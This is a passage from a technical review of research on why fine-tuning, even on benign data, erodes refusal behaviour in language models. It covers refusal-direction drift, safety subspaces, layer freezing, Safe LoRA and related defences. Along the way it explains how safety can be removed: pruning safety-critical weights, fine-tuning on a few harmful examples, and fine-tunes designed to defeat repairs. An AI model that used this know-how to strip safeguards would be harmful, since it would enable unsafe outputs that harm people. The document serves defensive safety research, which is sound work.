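A cosine similarity of 1 means the refusal direction has not turned, and 0 means the new direction is at right angles to the old one. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B were trained with LoRA for ten epochs on about 6,700 reasoning problems and 10,000 general instructions, all benign. The direction drifted in all three models and turned most sharply during the first epoch. In the Llama models, the drift grew with depth. In Qwen2-7B, it was largest in the middle layers, though it was also strong in the last layers.

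The cosine ignores the length of $r$, which also matters. Suppose the difference between the two averages is $(10, 0)$ before fine-tuning. If it shrinks to $(2, 0)$, the cosine is still 1, even though the averages are now only a fifth as far apart along the refusal direction. If it becomes $(10, 10)$, the cosine falls to 0.71, even though the averages are as far apart along the old direction as before.

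A fine-tuned model can still separate harmful from harmless prompts internally after it stops refusing the harmful ones. The new direction, which is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of prompts, may then reflect the prompts' topic more than any tendency to refuse.

Both problems may help explain a result from *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which compares fine-tuned models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. The cosine ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among models derived from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama, and from 0.71 to 0.98 among models derived from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen. Across a panel of 20 models, drift was only weakly associated with the loss on a four-part evaluation. Some models with a cosine near 1 had still deteriorated considerably.

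The original model's refusal direction can also keep working after fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a Llama-2-7b-chat model fine-tuned on medical data. Strengthening the original direction in the fine-tuned weights cut the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%, and that of another set of adversarial requests from 18.4% to 10.8%. The later layers evidently still responded to this direction, so at least part of the damage to refusal must have come earlier in the computation, where harmful prompts no longer produced a strong enough signal along it.

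### Holding the direction in place

If drift causes the loss of refusal, preventing it should protect the model. Du and colleagues tried this with a projection constraint, a penalty added to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\sum_{l}\sum_{j}\big|\hat r_l\cdot h_{l,j}(\theta)-\hat r_l\cdot h_{l,j}(\theta_0)\big|$$

The sums run over the layers $l$ and the tokens $j$ of each training answer. The penalty grows when an activation moves along the original refusal direction, and movement at right angles to that direction costs nothing. In one version a mild penalty lasted throughout training. In another, a penalty about ten times as strong applied only during extra epochs at the start, when drift is fastest. A third version added 1,000 safety examples to the second. The attack success rates, averaged over six test sets, were:

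| Model | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | Mild penalty throughout | Strong early penalty | Strong early penalty and safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

In these rates, an answer counts as a successful attack if it contains none of a list of stock phrases, but harmfulness scores from GPT-4o followed the same overall pattern. With the strong early penalty, accuracy on the reasoning task was about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. A strong penalty throughout training protected safety better than a mild one but reduced how much the models learned.

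Drift and attack success fell together, as expected if drift is a cause. But the penalty constrains the position of activations on the training text, and the direction can still turn, as in the $(10, 10)$ example. The penalty might protect refusal in some other way that also reduces drift. Llama-3-8B is a reason for caution, because the mild penalty reduced drift in all three models but lowered attack success on this one by less than nine points. The last column is even harder to interpret, because safety data without any penalty had already lowered attack success on Llama-2-7B to 35.3%.

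*RefusalGuard* provides a stricter test. It freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to the activations. To protect several refusal directions, the columns of a matrix $B_0$, it penalizes the part of each edit that lies in their span. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on ten harmful examples, attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded 70.5% of the time if the training used LoRA and 0.9% of the time if it used the protected method. For Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 69.0% and 1.3%, and three other models showed the same pattern.

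Without the penalty, the same kind of edits damaged Llama-3.1-8B rapidly, much as LoRA did, so freezing the weights does not explain the protection, and the refusal directions are more likely to play a causal role. However, Llama-3.1-8B scored lower on maths problems after protected training (67.0%) than after LoRA (76.0%). Penalising an equally large random set of directions would show how much of the benefit is specific to refusal and how much comes from restricting training in general.

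Together, the experiments support the idea that movement along the refusal directions helps cause the damage, but they give much less support for using the cosine to measure how much damage has occurred.

### Whether drift can be forecast

The first-order formula from earlier applies directly to the refusal direction. Replacing the log-probability of a refusal with the projection of a harmful prompt's activation gives

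$$\Delta\big(\hat r\cdot h(x)\big)\approx-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\big(\hat r\cdot h(x)\big)\cdot\nabla L(\theta_0)$$

Every term on the right-hand side is available before training. If the result is negative, the first step would make the model represent a harmful prompt less strongly as something to refuse. Unlike the probability of refusal, the projection does not flatten out when the model is almost certain to refuse, but the other limits of first-order forecasts still apply.

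Du and colleagues and the *RefusalGuard* team measured the direction during training instead. The nearest thing to a gradient forecast in their work is the interference score from *RefusalGuard*:

$$\text{interference}=\frac{\|B_0B_0^\top\,\Delta h\|}{\|\Delta h\|},\qquad \Delta h\approx-\eta\,\nabla_h L_{\text{task}}$$

The score is the length of the part of $\Delta h$ that lies in the span of the refusal directions, divided by the length of $\Delta h$. With five refusal directions and 4,096 dimensions, a random change would score about 0.035. During training on harmful examples, the score rose along with attack success.

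The score has two weaknesses as a forecast. It has no sign, so a change that strengthens refusal counts the same as one that weakens it. It also uses the gradient with respect to the activation, which gives the direction to move that activation to lower the loss. But LoRA fine-tuning changes weights, and the resulting change in a harmful prompt's activation depends on the kernel between that prompt and the training data.

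A short trial run looks more promising, because so much of the drift happens in the first epoch, but the damage may come later. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B along directions associated with safe and dangerous behaviour during training on 5,000 examples from Dolly. The model's safety score fell from about 5 to below 1, but mostly after the weights had moved a long way in the dangerous directions. Early movement could therefore serve as a warning if the developer knew roughly how much movement a model can tolerate.

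The clearest forecast from before training comes from *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which measures the starting model's probability of refusing the harmless training prompts and doesn't use a refusal direction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts in four rewritten versions of a dataset. Fine-tuning on the versions it refused more often did more damage to its safety on separate harmful requests, while fine-tuning on the original data left its harmfulness score almost unchanged (1.01 before, 1.00 after).

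This fits Ren and Sutherland's decomposition, because a training answer that complies where the model would have refused produces a large error. But the rewritten data exaggerates the effect, and the comparison used only one model and one random seed.

### Why refusal goes quickly

The speed of the change needs its own explanation, since a few gradient steps can undo safety training that took far longer. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models are elastic and tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. The model learns from a large dataset $D_1$ (pretraining), a small one $D_2$ (safety training) and a still smaller disturbance $D_3$ (fine-tuning). Let $\gamma_i$ be a normalised measure of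 how badly it compresses dataset $i$. The theorem states that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "of the same order as". If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, a small disturbance worsens the model's fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more under the same pull.

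The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once, whereas real training uses them one after another, and the order strongly affects forgetting. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and Ji and colleagues identify this assumption as the theory's main limitation.

They tested the idea more directly by training Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training started out safer, but their safety fell faster and levelled off lower. A parallel test with positive and negative film reviews had the same result. The initial fall was also steeper in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

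A fast initial fall could happen without any pull towards pretraining, though. A model that confidently predicts a safe answer makes a large error on an unsafe one, so its first updates are large however it learned to give safe answers. In a second experiment, training a later snapshot of a model on an earlier snapshot's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. Ji and colleagues conclude that a model goes back to an earlier state more easily than it moves forward, but the earlier snapshot's answers may have been easier to predict.

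Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for elasticity in individual examples. They ranked the Dolly data by the size of each example's gradient at the starting weights, then fine-tuned on 3,000 examples drawn from the top of the ranking, from the middle or at random. With Llama-3.1-8B, attack success rose from 3.2% to 15.1% after training on the top group, 9.8% on the random group and 4.9% on the middle group. Training on the top group also left the model's predictions closest to those of the pretrained model, with a KL divergence of 0.51, compared with 0.68 for the middle group.

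That result agrees with elasticity, but larger gradients also move a model further in general. Bach and colleagues therefore checked whether these gradients lined up with the path back to the pretrained weights. The size of a gradient was a better guide to the damage than its direction. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the average cosine with this path was 0.119 for the largest gradients and 0.104 for the middle group, and the middle layers showed no difference. Across the last-layer components they report, the correlation between gradient size and alignment with the path was only 0.18 to 0.41.

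### Rebound, and why refusal returns quickly

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive the speed of change from the kernel instead of the sizes of the datasets. Let $S$ be the probability that the model gives a safe answer. In the simplest case, the answer is one token, the training and test prompts are the same, and the kernel is the identity matrix. If safe and unsafe answers use different tokens, one training step changes $S$ in proportion to

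$$S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{-S\sum_i a_i^2+(1-S)\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound}}+\underbrace{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)\,p_i}_{\text{driving}}\Big]$$

Here $a_i$ is the probability of token $i$ among the model's safe answers, $b_i$ is its probability among the unsafe ones, and $p_i$ is its frequency in the training data. The driving term pulls the model towards the data. The rebound term opposes the model's existing behaviour, and is stronger when that behaviour varies less. The sum $\sum a_i^2$ is 1 if every refusal uses the same token and 0.1 if refusals are spread evenly over ten tokens.

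If $S$ is 0.9 and the unsafe answers are spread over ten tokens, the rebound term is −0.89 for a stock refusal and −0.08 for a varied one. The stock refusal should therefore erode about eleven times as fast under training data that favours neither kind of answer. When a refusal is nearly certain, $S(1-S)$ is close to zero, so even a stock refusal should erode slowly at first.

"Force" is a slightly misleading name for these terms, because rebound has no effect on its own. The two terms are the two halves of the ordinary error signal, and they cancel when the data matches the model's predictions. In the full theorem, rebound also depends on the model's predictions for the training prompts, so harmless data should erode refusal most when the model assigns a substantial probability to refusing those prompts, as in *Safety Offset Learning*.

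To test the effect of variety in refusals, Huang and colleagues safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of refusals, ranging from a single fixed template to many styles. They then fine-tuned the models on unsafe answers or on Alpaca. Models trained on more uniform refusals lost their safety faster, even when the comparison started from equal safety rates. The effect appeared with both kinds of fine-tuning data.

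Rebound worked in both directions, as expected. Models that had learned broad misbehaviour lost most of it after a few training steps on benign data, but the pull of pretraining would also predict this. A further experiment better distinguishes the two explanations. The team trained models to be safe, reversed the training until their safety scores were back near the starting level, and then repeated the safety training. Models with a longer first round of safety training relearned faster, although their scores at the restart were about the same. Results were similar for film reviews and emergent misalignment.

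Something from the first round must have survived the reversal. Huang and colleagues suggest that it survives in how the model distributes probability among its safe answers, even when safe answers as a whole have become rare. This could help explain why a few examples can restore a lost refusal. It is another reason a forecast based only on current behaviour will sometimes fail.

The theory assumes a fairly stable kernel, and the team could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so the experiments test only its qualitative predictions. The theory predicts that a model with very uniform refusals is at greater risk from fine-tuning, which could be useful before training because a developer can sample a model's refusals and count how often they begin the same way. By that measure, Llama-2-7B-Chat would have been a poor candidate for fine-tuning because its refusals have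 two stock openings.

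## Whether safety occupies its own part of the weights

If a model's safety behaviour depended on a few weights that did nothing else, the side effects of fine-tuning would be easy to predict. A developer could locate those weights in advance and check whether the new training would change them. Several defences are based on this idea, and researchers have tested it by breaking weight updates into simpler parts.

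### The parts of an update

The usual tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones. For the change $\Delta W$ that fine-tuning makes to one weight matrix,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term has an input direction $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$, called a singular value. When the layer receives an input of length one along $v_i$, the update adds an output of length $\sigma_i$ along $u_i$. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The rank of the matrix is the number of terms with nonzero strength.

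Suppose fine-tuning changes four weights as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2.1&1.9\\1.9&2.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.1&-0.1\\-0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values of the two terms are 4 and 0.2. Their squares add up to 16.04, which equals the sum of the squared entries and is called the energy of the update. The first term holds 99.8% of this energy, so the update is close to rank one even though all four weights changed by similar amounts. The update changes the output strongly for inputs along $(1,1)$ and hardly at all for inputs along $(1,-1)$.

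Fine-tuning might preserve a model's safety if its updates don't change how the model processes harmful prompts. Let the columns of $X$ be the inputs that a layer receives when the model reads these prompts. An update $\Delta W$ to the layer's weights leaves its output on those inputs unchanged if $\Delta W X = 0$. If this holds for every matrix that fine-tuning changes, the model responds to those prompts as it did before, even if it has learned other things. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this condition as a constraint during fine-tuning. It finds the directions along which the inputs from harmful prompts barely vary and restricts each update to them.

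*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a safety subspace, a small set of weight directions that affects safety behaviour and little else. Updates that change safety should lie mostly inside the subspace, and updates for unrelated tasks should lie mostly outside it. If the second condition fails, a developer can still protect the subspace, but the model will learn less of the new task.

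### Evidence for a small safety region

The best-known early evidence comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They studied two Llama-2 chat models and scored every weight by its importance to a set of refusals:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

This score is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if that weight were set to zero. They then scored the same weights on ordinary instructions.

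Deleting the weights with the highest safety scores stopped the 7-billion-parameter model from refusing harmful requests, but it also cut average accuracy on six general tests from 58% to about 35%, so those weights also mattered for general ability. Wei and colleagues separated the two better by first setting aside the weights that scored highly on ordinary instructions. Deleting the remaining high-safety weights, less than 3% of all the weights, made the model answer almost every harmful request, while accuracy stayed above 50%. A similar analysis of directions instead of single weights isolated about 2.5% of the ranks.

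More recent evidence comes from repairing damaged models. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, damaged several models by fine-tuning, then trained each one further on a single question about bypassing security checks, paired with a short refusal. The attack success rates were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 100 harmful examples | After training on one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
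| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair also worked after benign fine-tuning. Training Llama-3.1-8B to summarise dialogues had raised its attack success rate to 30.9%. The single refusal brought the rate down to zero and left the quality of the summaries unchanged.

To explain this, Zhang and colleagues applied the SVD to the gradient of the loss on a refusal. In each of four models, the 20 strongest directions held between 86% and 95% of the gradient's energy. They then compared the main directions of a single refusal's gradient with those of the average gradient over a whole set of refusals. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ hold $k_1$ and $k_2$ directions as their columns, the overlap is

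$$\phi = \frac{\|U_1^\top U_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one, and 0 if the two are at right angles. For three general refusals and four models, it ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. Two random sets of 20 directions in 4,096 dimensions would have an expected overlap of about 0.005. One example can therefore push a model in much the same direction as many, which explains why one can be enough.

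The concentration of the gradient is weaker evidence for a safety subspace than it looks. A layer's gradient on a single text is a sum of rank-one terms, one for each token, so the gradient on a 30-token text has rank at most 30, whatever the text is about. The overlap between the gradients of different examples is more informative, but refusals tend to open with the same few words, and those words produce much of the gradient. Equally short answers on an unrelated subject might overlap almost as much if they also shared an opening.

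The choice of example also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues repaired a damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat with a refusal about a specific kind of harm, the attack success rate ranged from 0.6% to 16.4%, depending on the category. General refusals brought it to 0.3% or less.

### Evidence that safety shares its directions

Ponkshe and colleagues tested the second condition, that unrelated tasks should stay out of the subspace. They started from the alignment update, the difference between a model's weights before and after the training that made it a safe assistant. Its strongest output directions, the columns of $U_k$, are a natural candidate for a safety subspace. Any later update splits into a part inside the candidate and a part outside it:

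$$\Delta W = U_kU_k^\top\,\Delta W + (I-U_kU_k^\top)\,\Delta W$$

The team fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful answers. The candidate subspace held no more of the harmful update's energy than of the maths update's, and no more than a random subspace of the same size would. But keeping only the part of the update inside the candidate subspace preserved more of the maths improvement, and more of the harmfulness, than keeping a random selection did. Any change along the main directions of the alignment update thus seems to have a strong effect on behaviour.

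A second experiment used a maths dataset in which 20% of the examples were harmful, a case a developer would care about. Fine-tuning on it raised Qwen-2.5-3B's maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. Keeping only the part of the update in the top half of the alignment directions gave 65% accuracy and a harmfulness score of 1.69. Removing the alignment directions instead reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions, but it reduced maths accuracy faster.

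A safety subspace might still exist outside the alignment update. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap, using the same measure as the work on single refusals. Harmful training and safety training change refusal in opposite ways, so their updates should share any directions specific to safety. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict. But the strongest overlap was between the maths and harmful updates in models that had gone through general alignment, and between the maths and safety updates in models trained only for safety. The results were similar in individual layers and for a model trained with DPO.

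### How both results can hold

The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues also found that the most important safety weights were important for general ability. Their 3% excludes this overlap, which is what Ponkshe and colleagues measured.

Comparing main directions can also miss a small component that has a large effect. Suppose refusal depends on only the second of two weights. Training on maths changes the weights by $(10, 0)$, and training on harmful answers changes them by $(10, -1)$. The two updates have a cosine similarity of 0.995, and 99% of the harmful update's energy lies in the direction it shares with the maths update, but only the harmful update affects refusal. A large shared component like this could arise because both kinds of training teach a model to answer questions in a certain format. The overlap results are strong evidence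 against defences that rely on the main directions of an update, but they can't rule out a safety subspace with little energy.

The answer also depends on the coordinates used to describe the weights. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety looks scattered because researchers search for it in individual weights. Suppose a layer computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and harmful prompts always produce the input $(1,1)$. Freezing $w_1$ gives little protection, because changing $w_2$ alters the output just as easily. If we instead describe the layer by the sum $w_1+w_2$ and the difference $w_1-w_2$, freezing the sum keeps the output on harmful prompts fixed, while fine-tuning can still change the difference to learn something new.

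Kim and colleagues choose such coordinates from the inputs each layer receives on harmful prompts paired with refusals. They then freeze the coordinates in which the safety loss has the largest gradients. On a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, four kinds of attack succeeded an average of 53.8% of the time after unrestricted fine-tuning. Freezing 10% of the original weights reduced this to 34.0%, and freezing half of them to 18.4%. Freezing only 10% of the new coordinates reduced it to 14.7%. Safety was thus more concentrated in the new coordinates, though not completely, since some attacks still succeeded.

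In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose that safety depends on a few directions, but that the model mixes these with unrelated concepts in its activations, which makes them hard to find. They separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, each meant to stand for one concept. They select the features that differ most between safe and unsafe behaviour and use them to set LoRA's starting directions for safety training. On Gemma-2-9B, this produced safe answers up to 99.6% of the time, 7.4 points more than full fine-tuning.

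They also prove that subtracting average activations, the method used to find the refusal direction, can't recover a safety subspace with more than one dimension. For a subspace of $r$ dimensions, the error is exactly $\sqrt{r-1}$, no matter how much data there is. This is because each subtraction gives only one direction, so repeating it for separate categories of refusal, as Joad and colleagues did, can give several.

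Finally, even if damaging certain weights makes a model unsafe, freezing them won't necessarily keep it safe during fine-tuning. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 examples from Alpaca, the attack success rate reached 94%, the same as without freezing. Even with 67% of all weights frozen, it reached 89%. Freezing helped noticeably only when they fine-tuned on ten examples, where it cut the rate from 53% to 23%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates a new route around the original safety mechanism.

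### What happens when the damaged layers cannot change

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested that suggestion most thoroughly, in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned six safety-trained models from four families (Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Yi) on between 5 and 100 harmful examples, three times each. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was fluent and contained a standard refusal phrase. All six models refused more than 90% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and almost none after training on 100 examples.

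They first tested whether the damaged models still represented harmful and harmless prompts differently, and found that the distinction survived, although the models no longer acted on it. They trained a linear classifier on the original model's activations and applied it, unchanged, to those of the damaged model. Its AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.995 across models, layers and runs. In 67 of 72 cases it beat a classifier that used only the words in the prompts, whose AUC was about 0.84.

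A high AUC after fine-tuning is poor evidence that a model's safety training is intact, because most of the ability to separate the prompts comes from pretraining. In a control experiment, base models with no safety training separated the same prompts with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for their safety-trained versions.

To find where in the network refusal had failed, Lee and colleagues ran the original and damaged models on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's activations with the original's for every token of the prompt and answer, then ran the rest of the damaged model. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, doing this at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of requests. At layer 15 it restored 77% to 91%, and at layer 18 at least 90%. The other models had similarly sharp transitions, between about halfway and four fifths of the way through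 the layers. Activations from a harmless prompt restored almost no refusals, so the effect didn't come merely from replacing activations.

The layers above the transition had also changed during fine-tuning, but they could still produce refusals when they received the right activations. Even so, freezing everything up to the transition failed as a defence. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, more than half the network, and repeated the training on 100 harmful examples. The refusal rate fell to between 0% and 1%, as it had without freezing. It also fell to 4% or less in the other five models.

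When the replacement test was repeated with the lower layers frozen, restoring the original activations in Llama-3.1-8B had little effect until layer 27 or 28. The damage had moved into layers that had previously worked well enough. In the other models, the new transition was two to nine layers above the frozen part. The original transition correctly described one fine-tuned model, but fine-tuning could also break refusal at other layers.

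Freezing did reduce harm in a way the refusal rate doesn't measure. The share of answers that contained no standard refusal but that an automated judge still rated safe rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these answers included an explicit legal or ethical warning.

Freezing also worked much better when there were fewer harmful examples. The control in the last column froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network:

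| Model | Harmful examples | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, lower layers frozen | Refusal, upper layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B (a Llama model) | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the protection held at 10 examples but had collapsed by 25. These results match what Wei and colleagues saw with frozen weights. Freezing the right layers keeps refusal almost intact through a little training, but with more training, changes in the other layers override it.

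Freezing may therefore suit a developer whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident. Lee and colleagues simulated this with 100 examples, five of them harmful. With its lower layers frozen, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, compared with 0% to 10% without freezing, and it learned the intended task almost as well. With 15 harmful examples, it refused only 8% to 14% even with those layers frozen.

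### Repairing the finished update

A developer who has the finished update can try to remove its harmful part. Lee and colleagues subtracted the two strongest terms of the SVD from the update to each weight matrix. Across four models and a range of training set sizes, this restored refusal rates to between 76% and 100%. They also ran a broader check on three of those models. Fine-tuning had lowered the average refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 95.5% to 1.0%, and subtracting the two terms raised it to 94.0% without making the models refuse more harmless requests. Removing two random terms never raised refusal above 26%, but random terms also contain less energy, so this comparison doesn't prove that the top two are special.

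That looks like strong support for a low-rank account of the damage, but it depended on a short fine-tune of only some of the weight matrices. When the team adapted more matrices in Llama-3.1-8B and varied the length of training, the repair became less effective:

| Passes through the data | Energy in the top two directions | Refusal after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 85% |
| 3 | 59% | 71% |
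| 8 | 61% | 34% |

As training went on, the update became more concentrated in its top two directions, but removing them restored less refusal. So the concentration of energy doesn't show where the damage to refusal is. The team also built a detector that measures how evenly an update's energy is spread, to warn of failed repairs, and calibrated it on 75 harmless fine-tunes. It missed 11 of 14 failures, ten of which followed ordinary training.

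Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, takes its directions from the alignment update instead. With $V$ for the difference between the safety-trained and base weights, the version that Lee and colleagues tested replaces an update $\Delta W$ with

$$C\,\Delta W,\qquad C=\frac{VV^\top}{\sigma_1(V)^2}$$

where $\sigma_1(V)$ is the largest singular value of $V$. In its full form the method applies this to every matrix, and in milder forms only where $C$ would turn the update far from its original direction.

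Researchers usually describe this operation as a projection, but it also makes the update much smaller. It multiplies the part of the update along each alignment direction by $(\sigma_i/\sigma_1)^2$, so the part along a direction half as strong as the strongest shrinks to a quarter of its size. In these tests, the full form left 8% to 17% of the update's original length. A smaller update would do less damage whatever its direction, so Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing the projected update with the original update scaled down to the same length.

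On two ordinary harmful fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, the projection restored refusal to 88–96% in one, compared with 48–78% for shrinking alone, and to 80–94% in the other, compared with 28–70%. On two others, which the team had designed to defeat the removal of the top two directions, the projection and shrinking gave the same results, with refusal above 90% each time. The alignment directions therefore helped in some cases, but a good part of the benefit came from undoing most of the fine-tuning. Without the comparison to shrinking, all of the benefit would have seemed to come from the safety subspace.

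### Comparing models that have learned equally well

A defence can look safe simply because the model has learned very little. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore tie every comparison of safety to performance on the fine-tuning task. They compared ordinary LoRA with Safe LoRA under several training settings, and for Safe LoRA they reported both the safest version of each model and the most accurate one:

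| Model and task | Version | Task accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths problems | Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| | LoRA, most accurate | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| | Safe LoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| | Safe LoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-3-8b, science questions | Before fine-tuning | 23.7% | 6.8% |
| | LoRA, most accurate | 77.7% | 5.7% |
| | Safe LoRA, safest | 67.8% | 6.6% |
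| | Safe LoRA, most accurate | 75.9% | 9.7% |

The safest Llama model improved only about a sixth as much on maths as the LoRA model, so its low harmfulness is weak evidence about the method. The most accurate Safe LoRA version is a fairer comparison because it learned nearly as much as the LoRA model. It gave fewer than half as many harmful answers, which is a real benefit. On the science questions, however, Safe LoRA made Qwen-3-8b less accurate and more harmful than LoRA did.

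The same standard applies to frozen weights, because a model that can change fewer weights may also learn less. Lee and colleagues reported task performance alongside refusal for this reason, and found that the result depended on how they measured performance. They took models trained on mixtures of useful and harmful data and removed just enough of each update to restore refusal. The models kept 98% of what they had learned when measured by the probability they gave to correct answers, but 28% when measured by how closely their own written answers matched the correct ones.

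### What a developer can measure before training

Several of these methods need only the starting model and some example prompts, and others need the finished update:

| Measurement | Available before fine-tuning? |
|---|---|
| Importance of each weight to refusals | Yes |
| Main directions of safety gradients | Yes |
| Directions of layer inputs on harmful prompts | Yes |
| Main directions of the alignment update | Yes, if the base model is available |
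| Overlap of the fine-tuning update with any of these | No |
| Layer at which original activations restore refusal | No |
| Effect of shrinking, projecting or truncating the update | No |

The measurements available in advance describe only the model, so on their own they would give the same forecast for every dataset. To forecast the effect of a particular dataset, a developer could adapt the interference score from *RefusalGuard* to weights and measure the share of the energy of the dataset's initial gradient that lies in a supposed safety subspace.

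The results of Ponkshe and colleagues give reason to doubt that this would work with directions taken from the alignment update, because training on maths and training on harmful data put equal shares of their energy in those directions. Kim and colleagues and *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* derive their subspaces from harmful prompts, which may work better, but both use them to constrain training rather than to forecast its effects.

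A subspace measured at the starting weights, like any gradient taken there, may become outdated during fine-tuning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in the opposite problem, where safety training damages general ability. The method computes a gradient for each of several general skills, recomputes these gradients at regular intervals, and removes from every safety update the part that would affect those skills to first order. It raised the average gain across safety and general benchmarks from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. If the gradients are not recomputed, a fine-tune that starts at right angles to every sensitive direction can still end up moving along one, depending on the curvature.

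## How curvature can bend training toward sensitive weights

In 2026 Springer and colleagues developed a theory of how the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can turn training toward sensitive weights that the first gradient avoids. The theory describes how harmless data could break a model's refusal of harmful requests even when a first-order forecast predicts no effect, and it predicts how quickly the damage should grow.

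### Sensitive directions and random updates

The theory measures damage as the KL divergence between the safety-trained model's answers to safety prompts and the fine-tuned model's answers. This divergence is zero before fine-tuning and can never be negative, so it starts at a minimum, where its slope is zero. The leading term in its Taylor expansion is therefore the second-order one:

$$\text{damage}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\big]$$

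Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix at the safety-trained weights, averaged over safety prompts and the model's own answers to them. Directions with a larger Fisher value $\lambda$ are more sensitive, because moving a distance $s$ along one causes damage of about $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$.

Springer and colleagues first work out what a random update would do. For an update of length $\eta$ in a model with $n$ weights, the expected damage is

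$$\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$, is the sum of the Fisher values over all directions. Suppose a model with 8 billion weights has ten sensitive directions, each with a Fisher value of 50. A random update of length 1 would cause expected damage of about 0.00000003, while the same update along one sensitive direction would cause damage of 25. Real fine-tuning can break refusal with a hundred harmless examples, so its updates must lean toward the sensitive directions far more than chance would allow.

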